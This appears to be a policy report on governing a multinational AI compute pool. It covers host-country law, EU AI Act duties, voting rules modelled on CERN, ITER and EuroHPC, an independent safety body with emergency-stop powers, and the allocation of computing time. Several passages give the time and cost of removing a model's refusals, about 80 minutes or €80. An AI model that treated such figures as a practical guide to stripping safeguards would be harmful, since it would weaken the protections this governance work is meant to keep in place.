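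CERN's site crosses the border between France and Switzerland. Its premises are inviolable, so officials of either country need the Director-General's consent to enter. CERN writes its own safety rules, and national law applies where CERN has no rule of its own. A separate agreement between CERN, France and Switzerland has governed radiation protection and the safety of the installations since 2011. CERN supplies safety files to the French and Swiss authorities, which carry out joint visits, and all three look for solutions by consensus. This avoids applying two conflicting sets of rules to the same tunnel. The French regulator can order ITER to stop, but neither country's regulator can simply order CERN to do so, so the arrangement depends on CERN's cooperation.

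An AI facility should accept binding outside supervision, as ITER does, because its managers and owners may gain from leniency. CERN's consensual approach works partly because the hazard is modest and well understood and CERN has had good relations with its hosts for decades. A new shared AI facility would have neither advantage.

However, the comparison with ITER has weaknesses. France had an experienced nuclear regulator and a licensing procedure long before ITER arrived, whereas no country has an equivalent system for AI computing sites. A promise to obey the host's law on AI safety could therefore require very little at first. The host of a compute site also has a weaker claim to decide on safety than the host of a reactor, because a radiation leak mainly threatens people nearby, while a stolen or misused model could harm people in any member country. The host is also likely to be one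 of the compute pool's owners and users, so its regulator might be lenient with national projects or curious about other members' projects.

The treaty could deal with both problems. It could name the fields in which host law binds the pool, such as cybersecurity, fire and electrical safety, and AI regulation. It could also require the host's inspectors to work with colleagues from at least two other members, as the French and Swiss authorities do at CERN. Finally, it could make users' data, model weights and evaluation records inviolable, so that an inspector could check how the pool protects a model without taking a copy. The example pool needs these clauses because it is a company and so has no immunity of its own. Whether a host would respect them in a crisis depends on enforcement.

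### AI Act duties at a pool in the EU

The most important host law for a pool in the EU is the AI Act, which places most of its duties on the "provider". A provider is a person, company or public body that develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. A facility does not become the provider by renting out the computers on which someone else trains a model.

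The EU AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to write technical documentation, give information about the model to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of free open-source models are exempt from some of these duties. Providers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act links partly to training compute, must also test the models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models and their physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

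That last duty affects the pool indirectly, because a developer cannot secure machines that it does not control. The developer needs the pool to promise a level of security by contract and to prove that it provides it. A provider also has two weeks to notify the European Commission once it knows that a model will meet the compute criterion. According to the Act's preamble, developers can know this before training ends because they allocate computing resources in advance. The obvious time to ask whether a developer will have to notify is therefore when the pool awards an allocation.

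| Activity at the pool | Who has the AI Act duties |
|---|---|
| A company trains a general-purpose model and sells it in the EU | The company |
| A university trains a model solely for scientific research | Nobody, while the model stays within that purpose |
| A member state trains a model exclusively for defence | Nobody |
| The pool offers a model it has developed under its own name | The pool |
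| The pool builds a public chatbot on another developer's model | The developer for the model, the pool for the chatbot |

A pool most needs its own rules for the cases in the two rows marked "nobody". Its contracts can require every project above a certain level of risk to accept testing, whether or not the AI Act applies.

The facility does have direct duties under other EU law. The NIS2 directive on cybersecurity covers providers of cloud and data-centre services above a certain size. They must manage their security risks and give the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident.

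### Adopting supplier conditions or negotiating a regime

The owners can adopt the supplier's conditions as a minimum standard for every site and member, or negotiate their own regime that the US government recognises as adequate.

The floor is quicker. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that opening a year late would cost a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its lifetime. The example pool would draw about 30 megawatts, so a similar delay might cost it around $150 million. That figure is rough because the estimate is for a commercial site, and a public pool loses research time more than revenue. A floor also lets the pool give all eight countries the same answer when a sponsor asks why its applicant was refused. Much of the work, such as tracing who owns a customer, is necessary for safety anyway.

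But supplier conditions serve American security policy, and a pool also needs protection from hazards they do not cover. The November rule controls who uses the chips but does not require anyone to test a model. It also removed the export controls on model weights that the AI Diffusion Rule had introduced in January 2025. Supplier conditions are also unstable. The US government announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026. A pool that had built its treaty around that rule would now need eight parliaments to amend the treaty.

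A recognised regime could cover both security and model safety, and it would protect the pool from some changes in American policy. *Export license exception expanded* describes a precedent, a 2024 American scheme that let exporters supply a foreign data centre without a separate licence for each order once the centre had met strict security requirements. Gayed reports that the November rule removed this scheme, so a pool would now have to negotiate from scratch. Its members have something to offer, since Europe, Japan and South Korea supply lithography machines and memory that the American industry needs. Brookings warns against threatening to withhold those supplies, which would invite the confrontation that middle powers want to avoid.

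The example pool should adopt the floor first and seek recognition later. It would put the supplier's conditions in an annex that its board can amend within weeks, and keep the powers to refuse, pause and test projects in the treaty, where a change in US policy cannot remove them. Two years of audited customer checks would give it a much stronger case for recognition than a promise made before opening. As an easy first step, the owners could use the US government's comment period on the November rule, which is open until 19 January 2027, to ask it to restore advance approval for publicly owned facilities that submit to outside audits.

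## Writing the voting rules for safety decisions

A treaty that lets a compute pool refuse, pause and test projects must also state who uses those powers and how many votes each decision needs. CERN, ITER and EuroHPC each have governing boards whose voting rules link votes to money in different ways. Their founders designed these rules for budgets, construction and purchasing, so a pool can borrow parts of them but should not copy any set whole.

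### CERN: one country, one vote

CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) gives every member state one vote in the Council, however much it pays. Most decisions need a simple majority of the states present and voting. Under the Council's current rules of procedure, states that abstain count as not voting (CERN, 2023). A meeting needs delegates from more than half of the states entitled to vote. In a council of 24 states, thirteen delegations could therefore meet and seven of them could pass an ordinary motion.

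Weightier matters need more support:

- The budget needs two-thirds of the states present and voting.
- A new research programme, the scale of contributions, and the appointment or dismissal of the Director-General need two-thirds of all member states.
- Admitting a member or amending the convention needs every member state.

It takes nine of the Council's 24 states to block a new programme, so no large contributor has a veto. The Council decides by consensus on a few politically sensitive steps, such as admitting an associate member, and a single objection is enough to block one of these.

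### ITER: weighted votes and a long list of vetoes

*Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2006) requires unanimity for a dozen kinds of decision, including choosing or replacing the Director-General, setting the total budget, changing how members split the cost, admitting members and changing the voting weights. On all other decisions, the seven members try to reach consensus and vote if they fail.

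*Proposal for a Council Decision* (European Commission, 2006) contains the draft voting rules that the members of ITER, an international fusion reactor project, negotiated. During construction, Euratom, the European nuclear community that represents the EU, has three votes and each of the other six members has one. A decision needs six of the nine votes, so the other six can outvote Euratom even though it pays five-elevenths of the construction cost. Once the reactor operates, Euratom has six votes, Japan and the United States have three each, and the other four members have two each. A decision then needs 11 of the 20 votes, from at least four members. Euratom, Japan and the United States together have 12 votes but would still need a fourth member.

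Under ITER's unanimity rule, a member that pays about a tenth of the cost can veto the choice of who runs the project. The rule has not stopped the council from functioning. ITER Organization's *Governance* shows all seven members, including Russia, meeting in November 2025. But if a compute pool needed unanimity to appoint its safety officials, any member could keep the posts empty.

At ITER, council decisions connected with French law on safety, licensing or the environment also need the agreement of Euratom, the host member. This stops the other members from voting to break the host's law, but it also lets Euratom block a stricter rule. This is tolerable at ITER because the French nuclear regulator can act without the council. In a compute pool with no comparable regulator, a host veto would mostly help the host protect its own projects.

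### EuroHPC: half the votes for the EU

EuroHPC's statutes give the EU half of the votes on its Governing Board. The European Commission casts these votes as a block, so nothing passes without its support. How the other half is divided depends on the decision. In January 2026 the Council of the European Union added separate rules for the gigafactories.

| Decision | Countries that share the other half of the votes | Majority needed |
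|---|---|---|
| General administration, including the choice of director | All participating states, equally | The EU and at least half of the participating states' votes |
| Strategy for supercomputers and choice of their hosts | EU member states | The EU and 55% of those states, with 65% of their population |
| Tenders for a particular supercomputer, or its sale | Participating states, by contribution to that machine | 75% of all votes |
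| Gigafactory strategy, choice of winners, terms for the EU's computing time (new in 2026) | EU member states | The EU and 55% of those states, with 65% of their population |
| Decisions related to a gigafactory's public governance body (new in 2026) | Participating states, by contribution to that gigafactory | 75% of all votes |

The 75 percent rule counts absent members, so staying away has the same effect as voting against. Members with more than a quarter of all votes can block a decision. Because the countries share half of the votes, a country can block alone if it pays more than half of the national contributions to a gigafactory. For example, a country that pays 60 percent of them has 30 percent of all votes.

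EuroHPC's voting rules are also the easiest of the three to change. The Commission sent its gigafactory proposal to EU governments in July 2025 (Council of the European Union, *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173 as regards EuroHPC*, 2025), and they adopted the law six months later. Participating states outside the EU had no vote. At CERN, an amendment takes effect only after every member accepts it, which better protects a safety power that a powerful member may later want to remove.

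### The example pool under a 75 percent majority

Suppose the example pool's eight countries vote in proportion to what they pay, and a decision needs at least 75 percent of all votes.

| Members against | Votes in favour | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The 30% member | 70 | Blocked |
| The 20% member | 80 | Passes |
| The 20% member and a 5% member | 75 | Passes exactly |
| The 20% member and a 10% member | 70 | Blocked |
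| All three 5% members | 85 | Passes |

The 30 percent member can block any decision alone, while the 20 percent member needs an ally with at least 10 percent to do so. The countries that pay 30, 20 and 15 percent need only one of the 10 percent members to reach the 75 percent threshold, so four countries can decide for all eight.

CERN's two-thirds rule would reverse these positions. Six of the eight countries would have to agree, so the three smallest contributors, which together pay 15 percent of the costs, could block a decision. The six smaller contributors could also outvote the two that pay half the costs, and those two might then be less willing to pay.

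A double majority avoids both extremes. If a decision needs 60 percent of the votes and the support of at least five countries, no country can block it alone and the four largest cannot decide without a fifth. This suits budgets and general policy but not decisions about dangerous projects, because the country that pays 30 percent could still block action against its own laboratory with the help of one that pays 15 or 20 percent.

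### Permission or veto

The same majority requirement has opposite effects depending on what happens if the vote fails. Suppose a decision requires 75 percent of the votes, and the national laboratory of the member with 30 percent wants to continue training a model that has begun to show skill at cyberattacks.

Suppose a board of eight countries needs 75 percent of the vote to pass a decision, and the laboratory's government holds 30 percent. If training continues unless the board votes to stop it, the other seven countries cannot stop it even if they all vote to, because they have only 70 percent. If training needs the board's approval to continue, the laboratory's government must find another 45 percent. Absences make it harder to stop training under the first rule and harder to continue it under the second.

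The 30 percent member could misuse an approval requirement by refusing to approve another country's run because the run competes with a company at home, or by giving its approval in exchange for an unrelated favour.

Risky work should require approval because wrongly allowing it can do more lasting harm than wrongly pausing it. Pausing a run on half of the example pool's machines idles 10,000 accelerators. At €2 per GPU-hour, that costs €480,000 a day, or less if other jobs can use the machines. Training software regularly saves its progress, so the run can resume close to where it stopped. But nobody can recall a dangerous model after someone has copied its weights. Low-risk work should go ahead unless somebody has a reason to stop it, because a vote on every student project would bring the facility to a standstill.

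Barring the sponsoring country from the vote has limited benefit because it can give another member a veto. Without the 30 percent member, 70 votes remain, and a 75 percent majority needs 52.5 of them. The 20 percent member could then block a decision alone, since the other six have only 50 votes. If halting the run requires a vote, that member could keep the run going by voting against a halt. Lowering the threshold to two-thirds of the remaining votes removes the new veto, but the members would still be judging one another's laboratories.

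Voting is also slow. CERN gives ten days' notice of an extraordinary Council session, although the President may waive the notice in cases of extreme urgency. ITER's draft rules require documents ten days before an extraordinary meeting. By comparison, the example run from the start of this report takes seventeen days on half of the pool, and removing a model's refusals takes about 80 minutes. Governments should therefore write the rules for risky projects and leave individual cases to someone else.

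### Who decides what

Governments should keep the decisions that commit their money, bind their countries or set how much risk the pool may accept, all of which can wait for a meeting.

A director should run the facility day to day and be able to stop alarming activity. ITER's agreement makes its Director-General responsible for safety, and EuroHPC's Executive Director must ensure that the organisation assesses and manages its risks. But directors are also responsible for keeping machines busy and projects on schedule. They also depend on the governments that appoint them, and a director who halts the largest member's run may have to ask that country for funding the next year.

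The pool therefore needs an independent safety body to approve high-risk projects and stop work immediately. Its members would be specialists in AI evaluation, security and the regulation of other dangerous technologies. In the example pool, decisions could fall as follows:

| Decision | Who decides | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Amending the treaty, admitting a full member | Governments | All eight |
| Budget and general safety policy | Governments | 60% of votes and five countries |
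| Appointing the director and the safety body | Governments | 60% of votes and five countries |
| Staff, contracts, maintenance, low-risk projects | Director | Alone, within the agreed rules |
| Emergency stop | Director or safety body | One duty officer, at once |
| Starting a high-risk project or passing a gate | Safety body | Three of five members |
| Restarting work after the safety body has stopped it | Safety body | Three of five members |

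An emergency stop by the safety body would halt the job, freeze the project's accounts and keep its files where they are, so that nobody could remove the model weights while the stop was in dispute. It would lapse after 72 hours unless three of the body's five members confirmed it. This would limit the damage if a duty officer stopped a job unnecessarily, and give the project's team time to explain what happened.

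The safety body also needs its own controls for the scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to machines. If the body had to ask the director's staff to stop a job, the director could delay it by telling them to wait.

### Appointment, terms, budget and dismissal

CERN's convention forbids the Director-General and staff to take instructions from any government, and it forbids governments to try to influence them. ITER's agreement has nearly the same wording. A pool should adopt this rule, which is easy to write, but the safety body's independence will probably depend more on how its members are hired, paid and dismissed.

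EuroHPC is a poor guide to appointments because one participant, the Commission, has too much control over the Executive Director. It draws up the list of candidates, and the board can dismiss the director only if the Commission proposes it. In the example pool, a panel of scientists and former regulators from outside the member governments could nominate two candidates for each seat, and the governments would choose between them by the double majority. If they could not agree, the sitting member would stay until they did, so no coalition could weaken the body by leaving seats vacant.

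The safety body's members should serve a single term of about six years, so that they have no reason to please the governments that would decide on their reappointment. ITER's auditors and Director-General and EuroHPC's director do have that reason, because they serve terms of three, five and four years respectively and can all serve a second. Staggering the start dates would prevent one group of ministers from replacing all five members of the safety body at once.

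Under ITER's draft staff rules, the organization would employ only about half of its professional staff directly and borrow the others from the member countries. Borrowed staff bring useful expertise, but they expect to return to an employer at home, so the safety body should employ its own people.

The body's budget should not depend on an annual vote. Under a 75 percent rule, the 30 percent member could cut off its funding by refusing to approve any budget. The treaty could set the amount for five years at a time and continue it automatically if the governments failed to agree on a new one. At €2 per GPU-hour, a year of the example pool's computing time is worth about €350 million. Two percent of that is €7 million, enough for around 45 staff at €150,000 each.

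A member of the safety body should be dismissed only if an outside panel finds misconduct or incapacity and six of the eight countries, with one vote each, then vote for dismissal. No single country could remove a strict member or protect a corrupt one. Disagreement with a decision would not be grounds for dismissal.

The rules on access to information should be written just as carefully. Every two years, ITER's council appoints an independent assessor to examine the project's management, with full access to staff, books and records. A compute pool's safety body should have permanent access to all of these, as well as to job logs, test results and the models themselves.

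### Would advisory boards be enough?

The Centre for Future Generations' blueprint requires governments to approve any large expansion. This is the safer default for new projects, because an expansion cannot begin if the governments fail to agree. Petropoulos and colleagues suggest a weighted supermajority for major decisions but give no percentage. If the threshold were 75 percent, a country with 30 percent of the votes could block any expansion.

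The design also protects the advisers from the managers. The Scaling and Deployment Board is outside the Executive Director's authority, and governments appoint its members at staggered intervals. Members of the Mission Alignment Board propose their own successors, subject to the governments' approval. But Petropoulos and colleagues do not set term lengths, grounds for dismissal or a separate budget for either board.

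These protections are of little use once training has started. Suppose the example pool had the blueprint's boards. On day four of the seventeen-day run, an evaluator finds a dangerous capability, and the Scaling and Deployment Board advises a halt the next morning. The Executive Director, who has the final say within management, prefers to wait for the governments. Their meetings require ten days' notice, so they meet on day fifteen. If a halt needs 75 percent of the votes, the sponsoring country blocks it alone, and the model is finished two days later.

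The blueprint's Responsible Governance Plan could close this gap. It would set triggers for stronger oversight as AI becomes more capable, and one trigger could give an expert board the power to stop work. But Petropoulos and colleagues are inconsistent about who must approve the plan. One passage requires agreement from both the governments and the Executive Director, which would let the head of the institution block a new check on its managers. Another gives final approval to the governments alone.

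An advisory board can embarrass a government into acting by publishing a warning, and it leaves decisions with ministers, who answer to voters in a way that experts do not. For slow decisions, such as whether to admit a country or build a second site, such a board is probably enough. For a run in progress, the experts' advice to stop should at least take effect at once and stand unless governments overturn it. The example pool should go further and bar governments from overturning individual stops, since a government that could reverse one would come under pressure to try every time.

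### Slow, unaccountable or captured

Independent safety review can be slow. ITER, for example, waited more than two years for its French licence. A compute pool could not accept that delay, because its chips would be going out of date. The safety body should therefore review only high-risk projects and have perhaps ten working days for each. A missed deadline would count as a refusal, because automatic approval would give applicants a reason to overwhelm the reviewers with paperwork. A public report to the governments would list every missed deadline.

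A harder problem is that five unelected people could stop work that eight governments have paid for. They would also have a reason to be too cautious, since the public would blame them for a disaster but would seldom notice a useful project that they had delayed. Several limits would help:

- The body could refuse and stop projects but not choose which ones receive computing time.
- It would publish its reasons, omitting details that would help an attacker, along with the length and cost of every stop.
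- Governments could change the safety criteria for future projects, though not for one already under review.
- An outside assessor would examine the body's work every two years, as at ITER.

These measures do not give a government final authority over its own laboratory. Some governments will find that unacceptable, and the treaty negotiations are a better time to learn this than an emergency.

The most serious worry is that laboratories will capture the safety body, because the people who understand advanced models best often work for the laboratories it would judge, or hope to. The US Federal Aviation Administration relied on industry expertise in a similar way. It let Boeing employees carry out much of the certification of the 737 MAX, two of which crashed in 2018 and 2019. The risk of capture is a reason to pay competitive salaries, bar members from working for the pool's users for two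 years after they leave, and have the safety body run its most important tests itself. It is not a reason to give the body less power, because an advisory board would face the same shortage of independent experts.

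## Dividing computing time among members and projects

A safety body can refuse only the projects it knows about. It can review every project if all applications go through one office, but it may never learn of some projects if eight governments each allocate part of the computing time.

### Merit at CERN, components at ITER

A team that wants to run an experiment at CERN sends a proposal to the scientific committee for the accelerator it needs. Referees examine the physics, the design and the cost, and the committee makes a recommendation to the Research Board. The board, which the Director-General chairs, decides whether the experiment goes ahead. Separately, the team describes the experiment's hazards, such as flammable gas, to CERN's safety staff and needs their clearance before it receives beam.

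Countries' contributions to CERN's budget do not entitle them to beam time. Germany, for example, pays about a fifth of the budget but has no claim to a fifth of the beam time. Physicists from non-member countries such as the United States work on many experiments, though participating institutes help pay for building and running the detectors.

The Worldwide LHC Computing Grid links about 170 computing centres in more than 40 countries, which store and analyse data from CERN's Large Hadron Collider. Each year the experiments estimate their processing and storage needs, a group of independent experts checks the estimates, and national funding agencies pledge capacity at their own centres. A review board then compares the pledges with the needs. Countries keep their machines, but the experiments decide which jobs run on the pledged capacity, and one acceptable-use policy binds users at every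 site. A federated compute pool could copy much of this, but its task would be harder because it would run unrelated projects for thousands of users, while the grid runs jobs for a handful of experiments that CERN has already approved.

ITER's members make about nine-tenths of their contributions in components, such as magnets and sections of the reactor vessel. A compute pool could similarly accept chips, buildings or electricity if its members agreed on what each was worth. All seven ITER members have equal access to the knowledge the project produces, although Europe contributes five times as much as any other member. They may use that knowledge only for peaceful purposes. Equal sharing is riskier for AI, because a member could demand a copy of a model that the safety body had restricted. The pool's treaty should therefore give members access to methods and results but not to restricted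 weights.

### A EuroHPC application from form to final report

EuroHPC awards its own computing time through open calls. Suppose a university group in Portugal wants to train a language model for chemistry. It could apply under EuroHPC JU's *Call for Proposals for AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects* (2025), which offers six-month awards and has its next deadline on 11 December 2026. The rules that EuroHPC JU (2024) published for an earlier AI scheme show the steps in detail:

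1. The group fills in an online form and attaches a project plan. The lead researcher needs an employment contract with an organisation in the EU or in a country associated with its research or digital programmes.
2. EuroHPC's peer-review office checks the paperwork and rejects outdated templates.
3. The supercomputing centre that would host the project checks that the work is technically feasible on its machine.
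4. Two independent experts score the project from 0 to 5 on excellence, on innovation and impact, and on implementation. It needs at least 3 on each and 10 in total.
5. Projects that pass receive time in order of arrival until the round's supply runs out.
6. The group accepts the award, and the host centre arranges access.
7. Within three months of finishing, the lead researcher submits a final report on the results. If it never arrives, EuroHPC may disqualify later applications from anyone in the group.

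The current call keeps the technical review, the three criteria and the order of arrival. It promises access within a month of the deadline.

Companies have three access modes of their own. The smallest, Playground, is for beginners (EuroHPC JU, *Playground Access to AI factories*, 2025). Fast Lane is for medium-sized requests (EuroHPC JU, *Fast Lane Access to AI factories*). Companies must use the third mode, Large Scale, for requests above the threshold given in EXCELLERAT's *Open Calls and Funding*. The biggest scientific projects wait longest, as IT4Innovations' *How to access European supercomputers in 2026* shows.

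| Access mode | Size of award | Review | Waiting time | Length of award |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | Small | Eligibility and technical check | 2 working days | 1–3 months |
| Fast Lane | Up to 50,000 GPU-hours | First come, first served | 4 working days | 1–3 months |
| Large Scale | Over 50,000 GPU-hours | Expert panel | Two deadlines a month | 3, 6 or 12 months |
| AI for Science | Fixed amount | Technical and expert review | 1 month | 6 months |
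| Regular | Large | Expert review, then the Governing Board | 4 months | 12 months |
| Extreme Scale | Largest | Expert review, then the Governing Board | 6 months | 12 months |

These waiting times are better suited to preventing wasted machine time than to safety. On H100-class chips, a Fast Lane award of 50,000 GPU-hours would be enough for nearly 1,200 runs of the 42-GPU-hour job that removes a model's refusals.

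Some projects skip the expert review. EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Access Policy* (2025) admits EU-funded research projects and the winners of certain European Innovation Council awards without further evaluation and gives them priority. The Governing Board can also give time to projects it considers strategic. EuroHPC JU's *Decision of the Governing Board of the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking No 65/2024* (2024) gave time to Destination Earth, an EU project that simulates the planet's climate and weather, and the board renewed the arrangement in October 2026 for another two years. The 2021 regulation published by EUR-Lex requires the Executive Director to grant direct access on request in emergencies and in cases the EU considers essential for its security and defence.

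If a compute pool made its safety check part of the scientific review, projects that skip the scientific review would also skip the safety check. The pool should keep the two separate, as CERN does with its hazard clearance.

### Which steps include a safety check

None of EuroHPC's three scoring criteria covers what a finished model could do. The AI for Science call has a stated focus on ethical AI but no criterion for assessing it. The supercomputing centres set most of the rules on misuse and security, and users accept them when they get their accounts.

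At LUMI (2026), a EuroHPC supercomputer in Finland, users may only do the work they were given access for, and they must obey export controls and sanctions. The project's leader is responsible for vetting each team member's identity. Staff may access users' files to keep the system secure, and may suspend an account without notice if they have good reason to suspect a breach. These powers are useful, but the terms don't cover dangerous capabilities, model testing or the handling of weights. If the Portuguese group's chemistry model turned out to be good at designing nerve agents, the group would not necessarily have broken any rule.

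The rules at Discoverer, a EuroHPC machine in Bulgaria, go further. *Discoverer Acceptable Use Policy (AUP)* (Kolev, 2026) bans work on weapons and military systems and requires written approval before a project departs materially from its proposal. Where the EU's AI Act applies to a project, its users must also manage and document the risks. This requirement comes closest to a rule on model risk, but the Act exempts models that researchers train solely for science, and such models are common on public supercomputers.

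| Step | Misuse | Model risk | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Applicant's country and organisation | None listed | None listed |
| Technical review | None listed | None listed | None listed |
| Scientific review | None listed | None listed | None listed |
| Accepting the terms | Civilian use, sanctions, approved purpose | AI Act duties (Discoverer) | Identity checks, login rules |
| Running jobs | Suspension for breaking the terms | None listed | Automated watch for intruders (LUMI) |
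| Final report | None listed | None listed | None listed |

The gigafactory tender adds security rules for whole sites. Data from a site's core activities, including its operating records, must stay in the EU, and the operator must protect the buildings, keep backups and plan for disasters. EuroHPC JU presents most of these measures as protecting "sovereignty", meaning the EU's control over its own technology. The regulation behind the tender also lists security and trustworthiness, under service quality, among the criteria for choosing the winners. These measures would make it harder for a foreign state to steal a dangerous model, but they would not reveal that the model was dangerous.

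The easiest improvement would be to expand the application form. Every applicant already describes the project's scientific aims, and could also state what the model is meant to do, what data will go into it and who will receive the weights.

### Central time and national shares

EuroHPC's review covers only the computing time that EuroHPC awards. Under the 2021 regulation, the EU receives time in proportion to what it pays, up to 50 percent of the time on the largest machines and 35 percent on mid-sized ones. The host countries receive the rest and divide it among themselves.

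The EU's share is smaller at the gigafactories because the EU may pay for no more than 17 percent of the capital cost of the computing equipment. The Council of the European Union made each party's access time proportional to its payment. If the EU and the host country each pay the maximum and receive 17 percent of the time, the operator keeps about two-thirds to use or sell.

The Governing Board sets access conditions for the EU's time only. In guidance written before the July tender, EuroHPC JU told member states that it was up to them to "manage, allocate and use the compute capacity that they will receive". Each site's yearly audit report must cover the use of the EU's time, whereas the equivalent rule for EuroHPC's supercomputers covers access time in general. Countries also sign separate agreements with EuroHPC that must contain reporting and audit requirements. Those requirements could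 cover national projects, but the regulation does not say they must record what users train.

Seventeen percent of a medium gigafactory after expansion is 12,750 H100-equivalents, which could perform about 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP in a year, nearly two-thirds of the annual output of the whole example pool. The tender requires operators to screen access requests, so the users should at least be identifiable, but the country concerned decides what they can train on national time.

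### What a 5 percent share can do

Suppose the example pool copied this arrangement and gave each country time in proportion to its contribution. A country that pays 5 percent would receive:

- Computing time: 175 million GPU-hours × 5 percent = about 8.8 million GPU-hours a year.
- Arithmetic: 8.8 million × 1.44 × 10^18 = about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

This is enough to train the 100-billion-weight model twice. It also exceeds 10^25 FLOP, the threshold above which the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. So even the smallest members could train a very large model each year without central review.

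The government could award its whole year's time to a national company without breaking any rule, and the pool's staff would open the accounts. If the company trained a model on half of the pool's machines, it would use up the time in about five weeks and could then take the weights home. The seven other owners might first hear of the model when the company released it.

Giving each country its own share of computing time would also weaken the central review. A project the safety body had refused could apply again for its own country's time. Two small countries could combine their shares for a bigger run, or a team could split a run across several modest awards, using each to continue training from the last saved copy of the model.

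Smaller national shares would help only a little. If the pool awarded half its time centrally, the 5 percent country would still have 4.4 million GPU-hours, slightly more than the 100-billion-weight model needs. The 30 percent country would have 26 million.

### Attaching the rules to the machine

If the safety rules apply to every job on the machines, governments cannot avoid them by using time they paid for. EuroHPC's host centres already apply their ordinary rules this way. Discoverer's policy binds national, EuroHPC and commercial users. LUMI applies the same policy on unused time to national and EuroHPC projects. HPC Vega's *General Terms of Use* restrict the Slovenian machine to civil applications. Governments have accepted these conditions on time they paid for, though none would stop a government's favoured AI project.

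In a compute pool, the treaty's safety powers should override every contract. At Discoverer, a project's contract overrides the acceptable-use policy if the two conflict, so a negotiator could agree to waive a safety rule. The detailed rules beneath the treaty's safety powers should change only through the governments' normal vote on safety policy, whereas LUMI's operator can change its terms with two weeks' notice.

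In the example pool, each country would still choose which projects receive its national time, and the safety rules would work as follows:

- The scheduler would run a job only if its project had a current safety clearance, which low-risk projects could obtain within a day or two.
- A refusal would apply to central, national and commercial time.
- The pool would add up all the computing time spent on a model, across every award and sponsor.
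- If the safety body refused a national project, the country would keep the hours and could give them to another one.

The last rule matters because a government that lost its time with every refusal would have a financial reason to fight each one.

Governments will object to a common review because a project description can reveal a company's plans or a ministry's priorities to rivals. But the reviewers would be the safety body's own employees, bound to secrecy, and other governments would learn only whether a project had passed. A country can use its own machines for work too secret even for that, and it has less of a case for running such work on a facility where seven other countries share the risk.

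EuroHPC could probably attach similar rules to its gigafactories without new legislation. Each operator must sign a hosting agreement that provides for EU scrutiny of the site to protect the EU's security and strategic interests. That agreement could require a safety clearance for all users, including those on national and commercial time. EuroHPC has not yet chosen the winning bidders, so it can still negotiate the terms.

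### Merit, contribution, need and price

How a shared facility divides computing time affects safety because it determines who applies, how carefully anyone reads the applications and who loses money after a refusal. Rules that apply to the whole machine do not settle who should get the time.

When time is allocated by merit, expert reviewers see every project and can spot a worrying plan. However, reviewers who score excellence and innovation may favour the most capable models, which are more likely to be dangerous. Allocation by merit also favours countries with strong universities. In the example pool, the three countries that pay 5 percent each might win very little time and start to doubt that membership is worth the money.

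Allocating computing time by contribution answers that complaint. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) applies to AI the findings of Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who studied how communities manage shared fisheries, forests and irrigation systems. Ostrom found that arrangements tend to be unstable when what members take doesn't match what they put in. CERN is a partial counterexample, since its members have paid for seventy years without receiving beam time in return. But they do receive jobs, contracts and training, and access to a particle beam is harder to sell than access to a GPU. The contribution principle probably applies more strongly to computing, so a pool without any national shares might struggle to keep its members. If the founders include national shares, they have to guard against the loophole.

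Allocating time by need favours users who cannot get it elsewhere, such as small firms and researchers in poorer countries. EuroHPC's Playground mode partly works this way. This approach brings in many inexperienced applicants with small requests, so fast approval should depend on the type of work as well as the size of the request.

Allocating computing time by price is the weakest option for safety. Removing a model's refusals costs about €80, so a fee would deter hardly anyone with bad intentions. Customers may also expect confidentiality, and an operator has a commercial reason to be lenient with them. The 2021 regulation limited this commercial pressure on EuroHPC's supercomputers by capping commercial use at 20 percent of the EU's time. The gigafactories will be far more exposed to that pressure. One advantage of selling time is that payments leave a record of who is behind a project.

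### Time for safety research

None of EuroHPC's AI access modes reserves computing time for AI safety research. Safety researchers can apply through AI for Science, but they compete with all other applicants. The gigafactory regulation lets EuroHPC give free computing time to projects that build open frontier models, provided that public authorities, scientists and businesses across Europe can use the results. The provision contains no exception for models that prove dangerous.

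The example pool could reserve 10 percent of its time for safety research, less than the quarter that the Centre for Future Generations suggests for the much larger institution it proposes. This would be 17.5 million GPU-hours a year, worth €35 million at €2 each, which few universities could afford. Researchers could use the time to train the 100-billion-weight model four times, for example with and without dangerous material in the training data, and compare the results.

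Applicants would have a reason to label ordinary work as safety research, since almost any improvement to a model makes it more reliable in some sense. A specialist panel should therefore ask what risk a project would reduce and how anyone could tell whether it had worked. The safety body should not sit on this panel, because it would then be judging projects it had helped to choose. Projects would still need its clearance, because some safety research involves deliberately making a model dangerous to study it.

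The pool would first set aside the hours its safety body needs for tests. Before that deduction, a reasonable division would be:

| Part | Share | GPU-hours a year | Who chooses the projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central awards | 50% | 88 million | Scientific panel, on merit |
| National shares | 40% | 70 million | Each country, in proportion to its contribution |
| Safety research | 10% | 17.5 million | Specialist panel |

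Each country with a 5 percent share would have 3.5 million GPU-hours of national time, a little less than it takes to train the 100-billion-weight model. The country with a 30 percent share would have 21 million, enough to train that model five times, so the common safety rules would still be essential.

Rules on unused time also need an exception for safety. At LUMI, a project that has used too little of its award by the halfway point loses some of the remainder. This keeps the machine busy, but a team could lose hours while waiting for the safety body to rule on a paused run, which would give it a reason to hide a worrying test result. The example pool should not count paused days toward deadlines for using time, and should extend the project by the same number of days if the safety body lets it resume.

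## Checking who the users are

The example pool's scheduler runs a job only if its project has a safety clearance, and the safety body cannot clear a project without knowing who is behind it. The usual method is a know-your-customer (KYC) check, which verifies who a user is, who controls them and what they intend to do. The check continues as long as the user has access.

### From banks to data centres

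Banks developed know-your-customer (KYC) checks to stop criminals from moving money under false names. The international standard comes from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries set up in 1989. *Tracking financial crime through code and law* (2025) explains that FATF's Recommendation 10 requires banks to verify each client's identity, identify the "beneficial owners" and understand the purpose of the relationship. Beneficial owners are the people who ultimately own or control a company, whatever names appear on its paperwork.

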